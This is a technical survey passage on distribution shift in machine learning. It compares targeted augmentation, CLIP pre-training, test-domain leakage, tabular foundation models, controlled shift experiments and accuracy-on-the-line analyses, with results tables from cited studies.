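Qu and Xie (2024), in *Connect Later*, turned the design of an augmentation into a procedure for cases where unlabeled target data are available:

1. Find a feature z that one can measure for every input and that accounts for most of the difference between source and target.
2. Estimate how to change z so that its distribution resembles the target's.
3. Write a transformation that gives an input a new value of z.
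4. For each training example, draw a new value and apply the transformation.

One of their tasks is to classify astronomical objects, such as supernovae, from changes in their brightness. Most labeled objects are near and bright, while most target objects are distant and faint. The feature z is redshift, the stretching of light that increases with distance. For an object with a redshift of 0.2, the augmentation draws a new value between 0.19 and 0.8, then rescales the times, wavelengths and brightness to imitate the same object at the distance corresponding to the new redshift.

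Qu and Xie first pre-trained a network with generic augmentations, then fine-tuned it with the targeted one. The table separates the two contributions.

| Training | iWildCam (OOD macro F1) | Camelyon17 (OOD accuracy) | Astronomical objects (OOD accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Pre-training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
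| Pre-training, then targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

On iWildCam, nearly all of the gain came from the augmentation. On Camelyon17, either the augmentation or the larger pre-trained model alone produced most of the gain. On the astronomical data, the two together added 18.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, so neither can fully replace the other.

Qu and Xie explain the difference between iWildCam and Camelyon17 with a condition from Shen and colleagues, that augmentation should link images that differ in both class and domain less strongly than images that differ in only one. On Camelyon17, the estimated links were 0.198 for a different class, 0.160 for a different domain and 0.152 for both, which meets the condition. On iWildCam they were 0.071, 0.116 and 0.076, which violates it by 0.005. This is weak evidence, because the violation is small and each figure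 averages only 15 pairs of groups. Pre-training could also explain the difference, since the Camelyon17 network learned from unlabeled tissue slides and the iWildCam network learned from ImageNet photos. However, SwAV didn't help in WILDS 2.0 either, where it learned from camera-trap photos.

### Better methods or better starting weights?

Most recent work on domain generalization starts from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar features. It can classify images without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing each image with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and choosing the closest match.

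Starting from CLIP has a large effect on real shifts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on iWildCam without targeted augmentation, its OOD score was 43.5, about 13 points above their smaller network. Network size can't explain this gain, because Qu and Xie trained the same large design from random weights and it scored only 7.8. Targeted augmentation helped the CLIP model less than it helped smaller networks, raising its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17.

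Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether newer fine-tuning methods generalize better or just benefit from large-scale pre-training. They used five DomainBed datasets and an open version of CLIP trained on 400 million images. Before fine-tuning, they gave each test image an alignment score, the cosine similarity between its features and those of its correct label. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.40, which often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, with the higher-scoring group containing the images that pre-training had already matched well to their labels.

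The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets and accuracy on Terra Incognita's camera-trap photos alone. MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training. MIRO penalizes features that move away from CLIP's. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and also uses CLIP's text features in its loss. The last row shows a reference model that also trained on labeled images from the test domain.

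| Model | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Terra Incognita, well aligned | Terra Incognita, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 16.5 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 | 16.0 |
| MPA | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 | 54.4 | 22.2 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 24.9 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 19.9 |
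| Trained on all domains | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 93.4 | 83.2 |

Here specialized methods clearly beat ERM, unlike in the original DomainBed study. CLIPood leads it by 12.6 points on all images and by 10.1 on the poorly aligned ones. But ERM is an unusually weak baseline in this experiment, scoring 6 points below the CLIP model it started from. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended and did not search for better ones, so a lower learning rate might have helped ERM. MPA also closes much of the gap by averaging weights, without any new loss.

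CLIPood scored 25 points higher than zero-shot CLIP on Terra Incognita, but only about 2 points higher on average on the other four datasets. Learning from source domains therefore helped with Terra Incognita's camera-trap images, which CLIP handled badly. On well-aligned PACS images, fine-tuning with CLIPood corrected 70 of CLIP's mistakes but introduced 179 new ones.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pre-training rather than learn new features that generalize. The results support a weaker version of this claim. Poorly aligned images are harder for every model, including the one trained on the test domain, and often show the labeled object as a small part of a busy scene. The researchers also set the dividing line at 0.21 because accuracy began to rise there, so the two groups were bound to differ somewhat. The gap between CLIPood and the reference model is better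 evidence. It grows from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones, though much of that increase comes from Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, the average gap grows from 0.4 points to 7.6.

Ordinary fine-tuning may do badly partly because it overwrites useful features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares CLIP before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features. Only 19% of the original features survived ordinary fine-tuning, while averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones preserved 43%. This fits the success of methods that stay close to the original CLIP model, though it doesn't show that the lost features were the ones that mattered.

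### Test domains that pre-training already covered

Web-scale pre-training makes it hard to guarantee that a test domain is new to the model. Teterwak and colleagues searched CLIP's training images for the nearest neighbors of their test images and found exact duplicates of some. A good score on a supposedly new domain may therefore reflect what the model learned from the web rather than from the source domains.

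Visual similarity to the pre-training images predicted accuracy less well than alignment did. When Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images by similarity instead, accuracy on PACS was 97.2% for the more similar images and 95.6% for the others. The difference was much larger on Terra Incognita, where accuracy was 60.6% for the more similar images and 42.9% for the others.

The problem existed before CLIP. DomainBed's networks start from weights trained on labeled ImageNet photos, and several of its test domains are also photos. To test how much this matters, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) compares two ways of training on the source domains. Fine-tuning updates the whole network. Linear probing updates only the last layer, so it depends more on the pre-trained features and less on the source data.

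Linear probing beat fine-tuning on Office-Home, 67.9% to 65.5%. On PACS, the two were nearly tied when the test domain was photos (97.7% and 97.4%), but fine-tuning was far ahead on sketches (77.1% to 45.9%), which look least like ImageNet. Fine-tuning also won on Terra Incognita overall, 48.1% to 37.6%. Yu and colleagues take a win for linear probing as a sign that pre-training has leaked information about the test domain.

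One recommendation for limiting leakage of information about the test domain is to start from self-supervised weights, or to train from scratch if the dataset is large enough. Self-supervised weights prevent leakage through labels, but they still come from ImageNet images, so information may leak in other ways. With self-supervised MoCo-v2 weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. This result doesn't prove that there is no leakage, since linear probing might do badly just because a single layer can't make good use of the features.

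They also recommend testing each trained model on several new domains. Oracle selection then helps less, because settings that suit three test domains are harder to find than settings that suit one. For three domains of NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings, oracle selection's advantage over training-domain validation fell from 1.26 points with one test domain to 0.72 with three. For the other three domains, it fell from 0.49 to 0.10.

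They then reran ten algorithms under the new rules on five datasets, leaving out Terra Incognita because its results fluctuated too much. SWAD, which averages weights during training, came first with every set of starting weights. It beat ERM by 3.3 points with both the original ImageNet weights and MoCo-v2, and by 2.0 with a self-supervised vision transformer. ERM came sixth with the first two and fifth with the third. Other ranks changed a lot. For example, RSC, which hides the features a network relies on most, rose from seventh to second. But with the vision transformer, the algorithms in second to eighth place were within 0.7 points of each other, so their order means little.

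Whether leakage matters depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers comparing algorithms want weights that contain as little information as possible about the test domain. To get the best model for practical use, Yu and colleagues suggest the strongest weights available. A public benchmark may mislead users if it overlaps with the pre-training data and their own images do not. A hospital's unpublished scans, for example, can't have been on the web, so a test on those scans is more informative than a benchmark score.

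### Vision-language models on specialist images

Camera-trap photos, tissue slides and satellite images are very different from typical web photos, and general vision-language models do badly on them without further training. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), the open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 4.6% on iWildCam, 16.3% on FMoW and 51.1% on Camelyon17, where guessing would score about 50%. Fine-tuning its image encoder on each dataset raised these scores to 91.1%, 72.7% and 95.3%. But InstructBLIP reached only 12.1% on iWildCam after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a pre-trained model on labelled data doesn't always work well. These scores may not be comparable with the WILDS scores above, which use particular test domains and metrics.

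Recent methods for fine-tuning CLIP seem to bring modest gains on these datasets. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 1.4% improvement in a harmonic mean of macro F1 on iWildCam. It also warns that longer fine-tuning can improve the fit to the training distribution while making the model worse on shifted data. *StarFT* (2025), which tries to keep CLIP from learning spurious features during fine-tuning, reports better ID and OOD accuracy on both iWildCam and FMoW.

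*When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation without labels on models that detect abnormalities in chest CT scans. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a scan with an abnormality a higher score than a scan without it, so chance is 0.5. One model, CT-CLIP, reached 0.713 on new scans from the collection it was trained on, but 0.499 on scans from an outside collection.

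Adapting CT-CLIP to each new scan did not close that gap. Changing the pre-trained model made more difference than changing the adaptation method. Mahdizadeh and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps only when the original model can already distinguish scans with an abnormality from those without it. This agrees with self-training theory, which requires most pseudo-labels to be correct, and with the failures Rusak and colleagues saw on quick drawings.

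The adaptation method must also suit the task. Standard methods reward a confident choice of one label, but a CT scan often shows several abnormalities, so these methods can suppress correct findings. Mahdizadeh and colleagues designed CARVE, which first estimates how many abnormalities are present by adding up the predicted probabilities. If these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 2, so CARVE raises the two highest and lowers the others. CARVE improved results most consistently where the original model was already useful.

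Simple processing errors can hurt performance as much as a distribution shift. Reducing the scans from 240 slices to 40 lowered CT-CLIP's AUROC on its own collection from 0.713 to 0.588.

### Pre-trained models for tables

Large pre-trained models now exist for tabular data too. Many of them take the labeled training rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without updating any weights. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models, including several versions of TabPFN and TabICL, with their default settings on three shifts:

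- **Voting** predicts whether an American will vote. The models learn from other regions and are tested on the South.
- **Childhood Lead** predicts high lead levels in children's blood, with training and test households at different levels of poverty.
- **HELOC** predicts whether someone will repay a home equity loan, and the share of people who repay differs between training and test.

AUROC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the shifted data, with the smallest drop on Voting and the largest on Childhood Lead. Models with better in-distribution scores generally had better out-of-distribution scores, and no model consistently did better out of distribution than expected from its in-distribution score.

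The two TabICL models were exceptions on HELOC, where they had the best OOD scores despite moderate ID scores. However, the ID ranking there is uncertain because the ID test set has only 278 examples and all ID scores lay between 0.70 and 0.74. Some of the loss may also reflect a harder test set. Loza and colleagues also compared models pre-trained on real and on synthetic tables, but they describe TabFM as belonging to both groups, so that comparison deserves little weight.

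The study doesn't show whether these models beat ordinary supervised training under a shift, because it didn't include tree-based models such as XGBoost, the usual choice for tabular data. Some of the models may also be impractical for large datasets. Mitra, one of the nine, accepts at most 10,000 training rows, and the Voting dataset has 37,548. Loza and colleagues report no Voting results for two others, TabFM and LimiX, because running them on it would have taken too much compute.

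## Experiments that separate kinds and degrees of shift

A method's results can vary greatly between datasets, but the datasets differ in too many ways to tell why. Camelyon17 and iWildCam, for example, have different images, labels and numbers of domains as well as different shifts. Controlled experiments keep the images and methods fixed and change only the shift.

### Three shifts made from the same images

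Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods in this way. They describe each image by its attributes, such as shape and color, and use one attribute as the label. They assume that a shift changes only how often each combination of attributes occurs, and not what an image with those attributes looks like. In the test data, all combinations are about equally common. The training data differ from this in one of three ways:

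- **Spurious correlation.** Two attributes go together in training. For example, nearly all hearts are red and nearly all squares are blue.
- **Low-data drift.** Some values of an attribute are rare in training, such as blue among mostly red and green shapes.
- **Unseen data shift.** Some values never occur in training, although the model sees several others and could learn to ignore the attribute.

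Wiles and colleagues created these shifts in four datasets of simple objects and in Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For the spurious correlation in Camelyon17, some hospitals supplied only tumor patches and others only healthy ones, with a few exceptions. For the unseen data shift, they kept the original WILDS split. The table shows what helped on average across the datasets.

| Shift | Most consistent gains | Other gains |
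|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation | ImageNet pre-training; crops and color changes |
| Low-data drift | ImageNet pre-training | Learned augmentation; crops and color changes; most domain generalization methods |
| Unseen data | ImageNet pre-training; crops and color changes | Learned augmentation; other generic augmentations; DANN |

Learned augmentation trains a network to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest, for example to make a tissue patch look as if it came from another hospital. This suits spurious correlations because it can generate the combinations missing from the training data, such as blue hearts and red squares when all the training hearts are red and all the squares are blue. Someone has to know which attribute is relevant and record it for every training image.

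The averages hide large differences between datasets. Under the unseen data shift, pre-training worked best on the datasets of simple objects, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17. In WILDS 2.0, DANN lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. The results may differ because DANN matched the source data to mostly healthy unlabeled patches in WILDS 2.0, but matched the training hospitals to each other in this study.

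The results for color changes also conflict with earlier ones. Wiles and colleagues found that color changes reduced accuracy on Camelyon17, while Sagawa and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, had large gains from augmentations that changed color. Wiles and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps when it imitates a real difference between images and otherwise wastes the model's capacity. This could explain why varying the two dyes works better than arbitrary color changes. But Sagawa and colleagues also used generic augmentation in WILDS 2.0, so the strength of the color changes or the large variation between seeds may also contribute to the conflict.

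The choice of label can matter as much as the shift. Wiles and colleagues found that the methods differed in accuracy when naming the shape of an object in an unseen color, but all were almost perfect when naming the color of an unseen shape. With less training data, generic augmentation did poorly, while pre-training and learned augmentation still helped.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that there has been progress over ERM, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that there has not, but their results differ less than their conclusions. Wiles and colleagues found the most consistent gains from pre-training and augmentation, both of which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already included in their ERM baseline in DomainBed. Domain generalization methods rarely did much better than generic augmentation. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), which Wiles and colleagues cite, also found sizeable gains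 from pre-training, better augmentation and larger models.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Real datasets don't come with a label for their kind of shift. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose two measures that can be estimated from labeled training and test data. They consider features that don't determine the label, such as the color of a digit. Let p(z) and q(z) be how often such a feature takes the value z in training and in testing. For features with separate values, the measures are:

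- diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values that occur in only one of the two datasets
- correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values that occur in both

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that half of the training digits are red and half are green, and that 90% of the red digits and 10% of the green ones are below 5. In the test data, 40% of digits are red, 40% are green and 20% are blue, and 10% of the red digits and 90% of the green ones are below 5. Blue appears only in the test data, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. Red and green each contribute √(0.5 × 0.4) × (0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.72 to the sum for correlation shift, and halving that sum gives a correlation shift of about 0.72.

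These two measures correspond closely to unseen data and spurious correlation, but they can miss low-data drift. If red examples fall from 99% of the training data to 1% of the test data but their relation to the label stays the same, both measures are zero.

In practice, researchers have no list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether an image and its label came from the training or the test data. They estimate how the network's features are distributed in each dataset and apply the formulas to those features. On variants of Colored MNIST, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0 as the relation between color and label in the test data approached the one in training. Adding blue to the test digits raised the estimated diversity shift from 0 to 0.93.

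Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. They then compared ERM with 15 specialized methods on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. The table gives accuracy for ERM and the five methods they ranked highest. VREx penalizes differences in loss between domains, and SagNet tries to make predictions independent of an image's style.

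| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA (faces) | NICO (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main shift | Diversity | Diversity | Diversity | Diversity | Correlation | Correlation | Correlation |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
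| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

A method gained one point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost one point for each where it trailed ERM by more than that. RSC, MMD and SagNet had positive totals for diversity shift and negative totals for correlation shift. VREx and group DRO showed the reverse pattern. No method had a positive total for both kinds of shift.

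The ranking ignores the size of differences, which makes this weaker evidence against transfer. SagNet earned a point on PACS for a lead of 0.1. MMD had the joint highest total for diversity shift, although its average accuracy was 0.8 points below ERM's. VREx's total for correlation shift is positive only because of Colored MNIST, where the researchers used target labels to choose models. Ye and colleagues warn that the ranking doesn't show that one method is definitely better than another. The results still show that none of these methods reliably beats ERM, even on datasets with the same main kind of shift.

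### Does a gain on one shift carry over to others?

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* reports the opposite, that a method that helps on one shift tends to help on others. The experiment covered 26 algorithms, 168 source–target pairs and more than 100,000 models. Three of the pairs were iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17. The researchers constructed the other 165 from five datasets by applying the three shifts from Wiles and colleagues, both alone and in combination.

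The evidence for transfer comes mainly from results averaged over the constructed datasets. A ResNet-18 without pre-training averaged 62.4% accuracy on these datasets, while the four generic augmentations averaged 69.8%. But the augmentations also raised accuracy when the training and test distributions were the same. The training sets had only 49 to 1,600 images, so any method that reduced overfitting could help under every shift. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more robust in the sense of losing less accuracy when the data change.

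The results on the three real datasets fit the claim less well. The table compares the average of four standard networks, the average of the four augmentations, and L2D, a method that learns its own image transformations.

| Starting weights | Method | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard networks | 50.1 | 25.3 | 77.7 |
| Random | Generic augmentations | 49.8 | 29.7 | 74.2 |
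| Random | L2D | 47.8 | 23.9 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet | Standard networks | 66.4 | 47.8 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet | Generic augmentations | 66.3 | 49.2 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | L2D | 64.1 | 45.7 | 94.9 |

With random starting weights, augmentation gained 4.4 points on FMoW and lost 3.5 on Camelyon17. The standard networks vary in size and design, so both figures are approximate. L2D was far ahead on Camelyon17 but below the average standard network on the other two datasets, with either set of starting weights. Pre-training raised the averages on all three datasets.

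The disagreement about transfer therefore seems to come mostly from which methods were compared and how the results were averaged. Pre-training and, to a lesser extent, augmentation help on many shifts. Ye and colleagues also gave ERM augmentation, and pre-trained weights on most datasets, so their comparison measures only what specialized methods add. Those effects are small and vary by dataset, and an average over 165 constructed pairs can easily hide that variation, especially if a few large gains dominate the average.

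The kind of shift may still matter. All 165 constructed pairs change only how often known attributes occur, so they can't show whether a gain would carry over to a change in P(y|x). A stronger test of transfer would compare methods on each shift separately and subtract each method's gain when there is no shift.

### Several shifts at once

In the constructed pairs, accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts increased, but the combined loss was not the sum of the separate losses. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift. Adding low-data drift or unseen values to it lowered accuracy very little, and on its own it was harder than those two shifts combined.

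Satellite images can change in several ways at once. *Mission Critical* (2024) notes that the images vary with time, place, wavelength and scale, and that social and environmental change can alter the relation between an image and its label. EarthShift, a benchmark from May 2026, separates shifts in time, place, scale and sensor. Separating them can show whether a model needs, for example, images from more countries or from a newer satellite.

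Testing each shift alone can still miss a problem that appears only when shifts combine, such as the FMoW model's low accuracy on newer African images. Comparing regions on older images would have shown no deficit in Africa, while comparing older and newer images averaged over all regions would have shown some loss but not where it was concentrated.

### Splitting a drop into two parts

With labeled data from both source and target, we can estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from a change in P(x) and how much from a change in P(y|x). Suppose a model predicts whether people have a high income, and employment type is the only input that matters. The numbers below are invented.

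| | Salaried | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Error rate in source | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Share of target | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Error rate in target | 15% | 45% | 30% |

The error rate rises by 16 points. To find the part due to P(x), keep the source error rates and change only the shares:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

The change in P(x) therefore accounts for 6 points (from 14% to 20%), and the change in P(y|x) accounts for the other 10 (from 20% to 30%).

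The answer depends on which change is applied first. With the target error rates and the source shares, the error rate would be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% = 21%. P(y|x) then accounts for 7 points and P(x) for 9, so P(x) is now the larger part. A compromise is to compare the two sets of error rates on a mix of people halfway between the source and the target, which is 65% salaried. The error rate then rises from 17% to 25.5%, which assigns 8.5 points to P(y|x) and 7.5 to P(x).

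Real inputs have many variables, so one can't list every type of person. A common solution is to train a classifier to distinguish source from target inputs and use its probabilities to reweight the examples. This works only for inputs that occur in both domains. If the target contains people unlike anyone in the source, there is no source error rate for them.

The P(x) part may reflect people whose incomes are harder to predict anywhere, a difference in difficulty that a test-to-test comparison removes. The P(y|x) part depends on which variables the data record. If self-employed people in the target work in different industries and the data don't record industry, a change in the mix of industries will appear as a change in P(y|x). Adding industry to the data could then help more than a new training method.

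WhyShift, a benchmark of real shifts in tabular data, applies such a decomposition to 169 source–target pairs. Changes in P(y|x) dominate in a large share of the pairs, and findings from milder shifts don't hold for them. This seriously limits the comparisons above, because Wiles and colleagues assume that images with the same attributes always look alike, and Ye and colleagues assume that the features which determine the label do so in the same way everywhere. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) likewise describes diversity shift as a generalization of a change in P(x) alone, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the features and the label. None of these accounts covers a case where metal roofs indicate wealth in one country and poverty in another.

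The decomposition can therefore guide what to do next. If the P(x) part is large, collecting unlabeled target data, reweighting the source data or using augmentation is more promising. A large P(y|x) part calls for collecting target labels or the missing variables.

### Stronger versions of the same shift

Most benchmarks test each shift at a single strength. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the strength by adding ten levels of noise to handwritten digits. They trained models with ERM and more than 20 domain generalization methods on clean digits and the lowest noise level, then tested them at every level. The table gives accuracy at three neighboring levels. CAD is a domain generalization method, and SD penalizes large network outputs.

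| Network | Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | SD | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points behind at level 6. With the ResNet-50, ERM and SD were almost tied at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6, though ERM's score there varied a lot between models. The rankings also depended on the network, as Mixup was far better than ERM with one network and far worse with the other.

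The researchers picked each method's three best models at level 4, which inflates the scores at that level and exaggerates the later drop. That can't explain why methods that scored nearly the same at level 4 differed so much afterward. Li and colleagues suggest that some models rely on small local details, which work well until the noise destroys them, so a test at level 4 would not reveal the problem.

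Artificial noise is a narrow kind of shift, but the ranking of methods can also change with the strength of a shift in more realistic images. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) resampled the training data of Camelyon17 and FMoW so that domain and label were unrelated, partly related or perfectly related. When they were perfectly related, one domain might supply only tumor patches and another only healthy ones. Supervised models lost accuracy as the relation grew stronger, and self-supervised models did best when it was perfect.

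Pre-training doesn't guarantee robustness to even a mild shift. Li and colleagues trained a new last layer on CLIP's features and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the digits. Both were accurate on clean digits, but at the lowest noise level CLIP's ResNet-50 fell more than 40 points further behind the network trained from scratch. They suspect that noisy images are rare in CLIP's training data. CLIP was only slightly worse under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation. Since Li and colleagues left CLIP's features unchanged, fine-tuning the whole network might have given a different result.

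Training on a strong shift doesn't always protect against milder ones. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled intermediate noise levels, but training on clean and strongly rotated digits sometimes reduced accuracy on slightly rotated ones. With photographs altered to imitate low light, adding moderately dark images to the training set helped with milder darkening, but adding the darkest images reduced accuracy on mildly darkened photographs and even on the originals.

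## Correlations across many models, and what averages hide within a shift

The controlled experiments above change the shift and compare a limited set of methods. Other studies leave the shift as it is and compare hundreds of models on it. They usually find that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, often so consistently that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. On such a shift, a method that raises OOD accuracy may just have produced a better model overall.

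### One point per model

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to large neural networks. They followed three steps for each shift:

1. Train many models on the same source distribution, with different designs, hyperparameters and amounts of training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and an OOD test set.
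3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. An improvement from 95% to 99% therefore counts about as much as one from 50% to 75%. On this scale, the points often lie close to a straight line:

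Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

Miller and colleagues call this accuracy on the line. They measure the line's fit with R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

On FMoW, R² was 0.984 across 162 models. On iWildCam, it was 0.881 for networks pre-trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. Miller and colleagues count iWildCam among the shifts with a precise trend, but this overstates the fit for networks trained from scratch, since the line leaves almost half of their variation unexplained. The trend was also less regular on another version of the dataset that split training and ID test photos differently.

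Camelyon17 shows no such linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and neither did ImageNet pre-training, but strong augmentation reduced it a lot. A hospital that chose among these models by ID accuracy would learn very little about how they perform at other hospitals.

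A correlation across unrelated models doesn't by itself show what happens when someone improves a particular model. Miller and colleagues therefore also varied one thing at a time, using CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photographs) and CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction of its test set. Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or using between 1% and 80% of the training data moved models along the line and rarely off it. They found the same on FMoW.

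Pre-training on ImageNet raised both ID and OOD accuracy on FMoW, but the pre-trained models stayed on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as models trained from scratch. Pre-training therefore helped OOD accuracy about as much as any other change with the same effect on ID accuracy would have. On iWildCam, the pre-trained models followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet teaches a model to recognize animals from viewpoints missing from the training cameras, which doesn't help with satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead.

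### Why there might be a line

The bound by Ben-David and colleagues limits how far OOD accuracy can fall below ID accuracy, but it doesn't predict a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the input x be normally distributed around yμ with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

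Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

Suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second term varies between classifiers, but it is small when the input has many dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have about 82% OOD accuracy.

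This explanation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifier has learned. If Δ points along θ, the second term is no longer small. Pre-training data that contain information about the shift can also break the pattern, as can a change in the shape of the noise. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of noise shape on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 when they added noise that was equally strong in every direction, and rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

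Real images are far more complicated than this model, so it serves best as a guide to when a line is likely. It suggests that a line is least likely when the shift reverses a spurious correlation, because the shift then directly affects something the classifier has learned.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a robust model should lie above it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

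ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit the line only to standard models, trained without any special measures for robustness. (They use a logit scale, which is very similar to the probit.)

For a hypothetical example, suppose that the line for some shift is Φ⁻¹(OOD) = 0.8 · Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.3.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
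|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 75.0 | 64.6 | +10.4 |
| B | 90.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 | −0.6 |

Model A has much higher effective robustness, but model B is still more accurate on the shifted data. If someone had made A by applying a robustness method to B, the method would have lowered accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data that a method causes. In this example, it is −1 point. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

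Some real models combine high effective robustness with lower accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including some trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. On one test of consistency across neighboring video frames, the adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their average relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 points.

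Most robustness methods gave models little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, and success on artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of it. The main exception was training on much more data. Among the most accurate models, the best of those trained this way were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line on shifts between datasets. But more data didn't always help, since a network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

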